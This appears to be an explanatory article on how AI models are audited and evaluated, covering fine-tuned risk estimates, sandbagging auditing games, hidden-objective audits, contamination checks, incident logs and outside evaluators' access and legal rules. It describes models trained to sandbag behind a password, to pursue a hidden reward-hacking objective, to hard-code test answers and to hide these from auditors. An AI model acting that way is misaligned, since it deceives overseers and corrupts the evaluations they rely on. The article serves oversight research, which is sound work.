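OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate the risk of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as they could at creating biological threats, using a web browser, and at solving hacking challenges in a coding environment. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release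 the weights. The fine-tuned score is better evidence than a prompted score, but it's still a lower bound, because someone else might train the model more effectively.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model that deliberately underperforms is sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, and a second team tried to work out which were sandbagging. The first team trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to do worse unless the input contained a hidden "password". It also gave two of the three harmless models odd habits as decoys, such as overusing double negatives.

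In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | Truth | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
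| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. Before they had fine-tuning access, they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

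Prompting misled the auditors because harmless models also improved with new prompts, sometimes unrelated ones, and some improved more than Cedar did. Cedar had learned to imitate the full probabilities of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result.

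Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from a test restored Cedar's performance. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on hacking challenges, the only tasks where Oak sandbagged. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so much of the gain from fine-tuning probably had nothing to do with sandbagging.

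Training also improved harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

These results come from one team of auditors and a handful of models. Sandbagging induced with passwords may also be unusually easy to undo, and the training might work less well on a model that underperformed for reasons of its own.

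### Searching for a hidden objective

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise, led by Anthropic researchers, in which four teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, which was a form of reward hacking. Reward hacking means seeking a high score from the training process instead of doing what the developers wanted.

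A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated the exercise with AI agents as auditors, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. The agents could chat with the model, use tools that interpret its activations, and search its training data. A single agent found the model's hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

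Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning the game. Searching the data requires outside-the-box access, so an auditor with only the weights could not have done it. The results may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had developed them on the same game.

*AuditBench* repeats this kind of test on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues built each behaviour into copies of Llama 3.3 70B by training some on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right, which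 is more generous than a real audit would be.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Kind of tool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
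| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

Access to internals helped on some of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained. On models trained on documents and given the weaker form of training against confessions, success averaged 46.9% with the five white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on comparable models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessions, they lowered success by nearly four percentage points.

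Even when tools that used a model's internals helped the agent, tools that used only its outputs sometimes helped more. By chat, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 investigations. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features, raised this to eight, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

The agent often had useful evidence but failed to use it. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder identified features related to the format of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The honesty adjustment made some models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable investigator might handle both problems better.

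*AuditBench* fits poorly with Casper and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't show that ordinary black-box access is enough. Its three best tools require the evaluator to change or bypass the chat template. Evaluators who host the weights can do this, but a website or commercial API usually applies the template itself. Most customers have access closer to the chat-only condition, which had a success rate of 35.5%. The agent in *AuditBench* also couldn't fine-tune the model or search its training data, two uses of deeper access that had helped in the other games.

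### When the reasoning is hidden

Many closed models return only a summary of their reasoning, or leave it out entirely. Suppose an agent reports the wrong number of patients in a medical trial. An evaluator who runs the scaffold can see in its log which page the agent opened. The full reasoning might show that the agent then read the wrong row of a table or added two groups twice. A summary such as "checked the enrolment figures" fits either mistake, so the evaluator can't tell from it what to fix.

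An agent can also get the right answer without solving the problem. It may find a coding test's expected answers in the repository, or repeat a published solution to a research question from its training data. The scaffold's log shows that the agent opened the file containing the answers, but recall involves no action to log, so only the reasoning could reveal it. An evaluator using a website that shows only final answers may miss both. The reasoning may also include a guess that the task is a test, which would be a reason to doubt that the agent behaves the same way elsewhere.

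Auditors can misinterpret a model's reasoning even when they can read all of it. In the sandbagging game, they could read everything the models wrote. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, one model, Cedar, noted that chairs aren't instruments, counted them anyway, and answered eight instead of 11. This looked like an honest mistake by a weak model, but Cedar was failing on purpose. An AI tool reading the transcripts of another model, Baobab, made the opposite error. It took nonsense such as "33.9 - 105.7 = 33.9" as a sign that Baobab was failing on purpose, when it wasn't.

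### Checking for training-data contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. The available checks depend on access.

| Access | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Compare scores on published questions with scores on new or reworded ones | The new questions may be harder |
| Outputs | Give the start of a question and see whether the model completes it word for word | A model may have seen a text without being able to recite it |
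| Probabilities | Test whether the model finds the published text unusually likely | Common phrases are likely anyway |
| Training data | Search for the questions and answers | Simple searches miss paraphrases and translations |

Probabilities allow a neat statistical test when a benchmark's questions are in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the published file has no reason to find that order more likely than any other. The evaluator calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole text in the published order, then does the same for $m$ random orders. If $k$ of the random orders are at least as likely as the published one, the p-value is

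$$
p=\frac{k+1}{m+1}.
$$

Suppose a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark file with its questions in the published order than to the same file in any of 999 random orders. The p-value is then $p=0.001$, which is strong evidence that the file was in the training data, though it wouldn't show how much the model's score had benefited. A high p-value wouldn't rule this out, because the model might have seen the questions separately or in a different order. The test requires the model's probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, which anyone hosting the weights can calculate.

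Fine-tuning every model before a test, as Wang and Heckel did, can even out differences in how familiar the models are with a type of question, but it wouldn't make a model forget answers it had memorised.

The training data give the most direct evidence, but open weights don't include them. Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest training data, which helps evaluators choose questions written after that date. Cen and Alur warn that a single date can hide that a model's knowledge is more current for some tasks than for others.

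Other problems are much easier to find in the data than in the weights. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful content and child sexual abuse material that earlier checks had overlooked. Someone with only the weights of a model trained on such a dataset could not have discovered this directly. Open weights also don't come with the developer's internal test results, from which an auditor could learn what the company already knew and where further tests would be most useful.

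### What logs reveal that weights do not

After an incident, investigators need to know what a particular agent did on a particular day. The weights don't record which instructions it received, which documents its software retrieved or which tools it called.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone might have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model, planted false information in the documents the assistant searches, or slipped instructions into its input. The vendor might have changed the model, or the checks on transactions might have been too weak.

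The firm has the deployment records but not the weights. It replays the suspicious document and finds that the document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. It also confirms from its logs that the transaction checks ran as configured. The model's vendor can examine the fine-tuning data without the firm's logs, and it traces the steering to poisoned examples. A regulator who can only query the assistant can show that it behaves badly but not why, and the vendor has already updated the model by the time the regulator investigates.

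The evidence also disappears at different speeds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it from shortest-lived to longest-lived: the model's working memory on the chip, which the next request may overwrite; the assembled context, logs and document store; and the weights and training data. The firm that first notices the harm can often reach the short-lived evidence but not the weights or training data, which usually stay with the vendor.

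An evaluator who hosts an open-weight model can log their own runs in full, but not anyone else's. If another company's agent runs the same weights and causes harm, the evaluator can test whether the model is capable of the same behaviour. To find out what happened, the evaluator needs that company's records, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, tool calls and permissions in force. If the company didn't save this context when the agent acted, nobody can recover it from the weights. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which should make such gaps less common.

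Even complete records may not let an investigator reproduce the incident, because the same inputs can produce different outputs. The records can still show, for example, whether the agent received a malicious instruction before it made the payment or whether a person approved the payment.

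## How do outside evaluators get more than public access to closed systems?

An AI company can let outside evaluators do much more with a closed model than customers can, without giving them a copy of the weights. Most evaluators who have this access got it because the company agreed. Governments are starting to claim a right to such access, and the European Union has put that right into law.

### Between a customer account and the weights

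Early access lets evaluators test a model before its public release, so their findings can affect the decision to release it. Developers may also offer checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different points in training. But the developer may keep changing the model during the tests, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out, so the version evaluators examined may differ from the one customers get.

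Developers can also give evaluators a "helpful-only" model, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. If such a model tries to help with a cyberattack and fails, that is better evidence that it can't help than a refusal would be, unless the model is deliberately underperforming.

Seeing the model's full reasoning also helps evaluators tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. Some vendors that give customers only a summary of the reasoning have shown evaluators more, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators sometimes received a fixed set of examples, without the reasoning behind each new answer.

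Fine-tuning through an API lets evaluators train a closed model without having its weights. They upload examples, the company trains a copy on its own servers, and the evaluators test the result. To learn what a malicious user could do with the model, they need a service that accepts harmful examples, which a commercial service would normally reject.

Evaluators can also work on the company's premises. In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes their access to internal systems as equivalent to an employee's.

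The evaluation company Apollo Research argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do harm in that time, for example by poisoning its successor's training. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents, which an evaluator can't learn by querying the finished model. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but both points hold regardless of who does the evaluation.

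OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR, on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

### Three proposed access levels

*Expanding External Access* sorts these arrangements into three Access Levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the level before it.

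| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Early queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, full reasoning, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, sampling controls, log probabilities, classifier responses | All activations and gradients, custom training objectives, the classifiers themselves |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the company chose them |
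| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings and tool configurations | Design of the scaffold |
| Company's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and measured performance | Nothing | Thresholds, safety training data, internal access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
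| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Release decisions that depend on the evaluation |

AL1 gives evaluators far more access than an ordinary API customer has, although the paper calls it "black-box". An AL1 evaluator can remove the model's refusals, read its reasoning and learn how its safety filters work. The label "minimal information" is also misleading, because elsewhere the paper classes the design of those filters as "substantial" information.

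According to the paper, companies could clearly provide AL2 already. It reports no known case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. This is based on public information, so it may miss private arrangements.

### Running a test without copying the weights

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site evaluation because the company can directly control who sees what. But governments may resist letting foreign evaluators into sensitive facilities, and AI has no international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The paper therefore also describes ways to evaluate systems remotely.

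Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a probe can tell from a closed model's activations that the model is lying. Combining several of the components that Tlaie and Farrell describe, the evaluator and the company could proceed as follows:

1. The company computes a digest of the weights and records it in a log that neither side can alter afterwards.
2. Both sides sign a contract that lists the permitted tests and outputs. The company opens an account that closes automatically on an agreed date.
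3. The evaluator tries out the test code on an open-weight model, then sends it to the company's servers in encrypted form.
4. A trusted execution environment, which even the machine's operator can't look into, loads the code and the weights. It recomputes the digest and stops if the result doesn't match the log.
5. The code gives the model thousands of questions, trains the probe on some of the activations and measures its accuracy on the rest.
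6. A filter lets out only the agreed results, such as the accuracy, and limits their size.
7. The log records which code ran, when it ran and what came out.

The size limit protects the weights even if someone hides stolen data in the results. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up $10^{12}$ bytes. If the filter releases at most 10 megabytes a day, copying the whole model would take

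$$
\frac{10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{10^{7}\text{ bytes per day}}=10^{5}\text{ days}\approx 274\text{ years}.
$$

The same limit constrains the evaluator. If one layer's activations for one token are 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, the evaluator can export only 500 such sets per day. The evaluator therefore has to do the analysis inside the protected environment, and may need a new agreement to investigate an unexpected result.

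This set-up still requires trust. The digest proves that the environment loaded the file the company had recorded, but not that customers use the same model. The company may also want to check the evaluator's code for anything malicious before running it. The company would then know the test questions and could train a later model on them.

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought hardware-based trusted execution environments were the most promising way to protect the weights, but didn't know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, was further from practical use on large language models. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* still described such tools as too inefficient for reliable use at scale.

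A simpler option is an API that returns selected activations or gradients. The weights stay on the company's servers, but the evaluator has to trust the company to return the real values.

### What companies have granted so far

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessors had the same access as the public, and that deeper access "remains dependent on developer discretion". Companies negotiated each arrangement separately, under confidential contracts, and could influence an evaluation's timing, scope and publication. They rarely gave access more than a few weeks before launch. The most generous pilots Brundage and colleagues knew of offered API testing, some internal documents, the model's reasoning, helpful-only versions of the model, one staff interview and private assurances from the company.

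Evaluators also had practical problems with the access they got. Companies updated models during an evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, or switched to a compressed or weaker version without notice when servers were busy. Some set very low request limits. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions.

Some of the evidence comes from the contributors' own experience, because few contracts are public. Several of them work for METR or Apollo, which would benefit from more demand for audits, though staff there are also the most likely to know what companies allow. The finding predates the embedded evaluator arrangements of autumn 2026, which gave a few organisations more access but still depended on the companies' consent.

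The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access*. Evaluators with so little time have to rely mainly on existing tests. Claude rarely behaved deceptively in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised them as tests. With more time, evaluators could have built tests that were harder to recognise, and full transcripts of Anthropic's own tests might have helped to resolve Apollo's concern.

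The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have had more access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their safety classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores, design details and known weaknesses. An outsider can see that a filter blocked a prompt, but an evaluator with the scores can also see how close the prompt came to getting through and adjust the next attempt.

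In a 2025 evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator who gets such a statement instead of the results has to trust the company. In its analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also had to rely on private statements from OpenAI to estimate how capable the company's future models might be.

A wider exercise in early 2026 covered agents that companies used internally. These agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth, according to METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026). The findings were based partly on what the companies told METR about their use of agents. Evaluators could not have done this study with a customer account, because the agents weren't on sale.

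### Why companies limit access

The most serious risk is theft of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell list threats to remote evaluations that range from an evaluator carelessly storing a password to government hackers breaking into the evaluation system. Evaluators answer that they can do even white-box analysis without receiving the weights, as the secure set-up shows. This is a good answer to ordinary copying, but an attacker with a state's resources might still get into the servers.

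Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Someone who can see log probabilities may work out parts of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who works with several companies may accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Confidentiality agreements help, and so does giving each person access only to what they need. Financial auditors already handle their clients' secrets under similar rules.

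This access can also be misused. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of successful tricks would help others get past the filters. Companies can screen staff, log every request and close accounts on a fixed date. They can't make a published weakness secret again, so evaluators may have to withhold some details permanently.

Company staff also have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, and a month of testing may delay a release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests standard procedures and a single contact person, which would reduce negotiation but not the delay from testing. It concludes that companies can probably manage all these risks. That is plausible for AL1 and AL2, which consist largely of access that companies have already given to someone, but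 much less experience supports it for AL3.

### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

An evaluator who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over its current one. Brundage and colleagues describe this as an implicit pressure to soften findings, which can exist even without a threat from the company. Money can add to the pressure, because AI companies pay for some assessments, though philanthropists fund others. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

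The standard warning from financial auditing is the collapse of the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. A strict audit therefore put more than the audit fee at risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could also pay for audits. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and Brundage and colleagues don't choose one.

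Changing who pays auditors wouldn't solve the problem of access, because an auditor paid by an insurer would still need the company to open its systems. A group of organisations made this objection in a September 2026 letter to US Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). They argued that under voluntary transparency, outsiders see only what companies allow, and that audits should be both independent and mandatory. With a legal right of access, evaluators could publish harsh findings without losing their next evaluation, provided the company couldn't choose a friendlier evaluator.

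### What the rules allow and require

An ordinary user evaluating an agent through its website has to follow the company's terms of service. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit extracting output by automated means, and Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit access by bots or scripts without an API key. Such terms also commonly forbid bypassing safety measures, which evaluators have to attempt in order to test them.

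Special access doesn't suit every test, because a company might treat known testers differently. To learn whether the company notices someone spreading a harmful project across several accounts, for example, evaluators have to behave like ordinary users, which may mean breaking its terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a rule that would protect researchers from penalties if they act in good faith and follow established practices. This is still a proposal, so researchers who break a website's terms risk losing their accounts or facing legal action unless the company has agreed to the work.

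Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the company's invitation, either to investigate systemic risks or when the company's documents aren't enough to judge compliance. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. It has had this power since August 2, 2026, and can fine a company that refuses. Academics and private auditors can't use the power on their own initiative.

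The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it by January 2026. The code calls for independent external evaluations of the riskiest models, if the company can find qualified evaluators, and describes 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. It also requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define this precisely. *Expanding External Access* interprets it as at least AL1, but notes that other interpretations are possible.

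OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on September 29, 2026. In early December, they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with no penalty for missing the date.

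Three bills in Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, by which time companies would probably have replaced today's models. The other two bills would rely on independent organisations instead.

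Anthropic has also drafted a bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, though evaluators might still hope that a mild report would bring more work. Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after critics said it would make dangerous models harder to stop, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

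| Rule | What it does for evaluators | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Website terms | Restrict automated tests | In force, as contracts |
| Safe harbour for researchers | Would protect good-faith tests | Proposal |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Lets the Commission and its experts obtain access | In force |
| EU code of practice | Calls for external evaluators with appropriate access | In operation, voluntary |
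| White House accord | Companies promise to hire external auditors | Signed, voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | Would place government evaluators in companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Would require independent tests and approval before release | Bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Would set up independent tests, without binding federal safety standards | Bill, not law |
| Anthropic's draft | Would create registered evaluators whom companies could pay | Under revision |

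### Deeper inspection that outsiders can't repeat

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an embedded evaluator may have to leave out. Anthropic announced METR's access on October 15, 2026, and three weeks later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that depends on internal records and work the public never sees.

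Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

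Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain what to make of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as the accuracy of its reporting, and another expert who saw the same records might disagree.

The same difficulty affects tests of a model. An evaluator may measure what a helpful-only version can do and publish both the questions and the score, but nobody else can rerun the test because the company never releases that version. If the evaluator used an early checkpoint, the company may not even keep it. The result may still be a better estimate of the model's abilities than any public test could provide.

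A second evaluator could repeat the work if the company kept the same model and records and granted the same access. This would reveal mistakes by the first evaluator, although the company would control both attempts unless a regulator chose the second team. Evaluators can also publish their test code with results from an open-weight model. Other researchers could then run the code and find errors in the method, but they could not verify the closed model's score.
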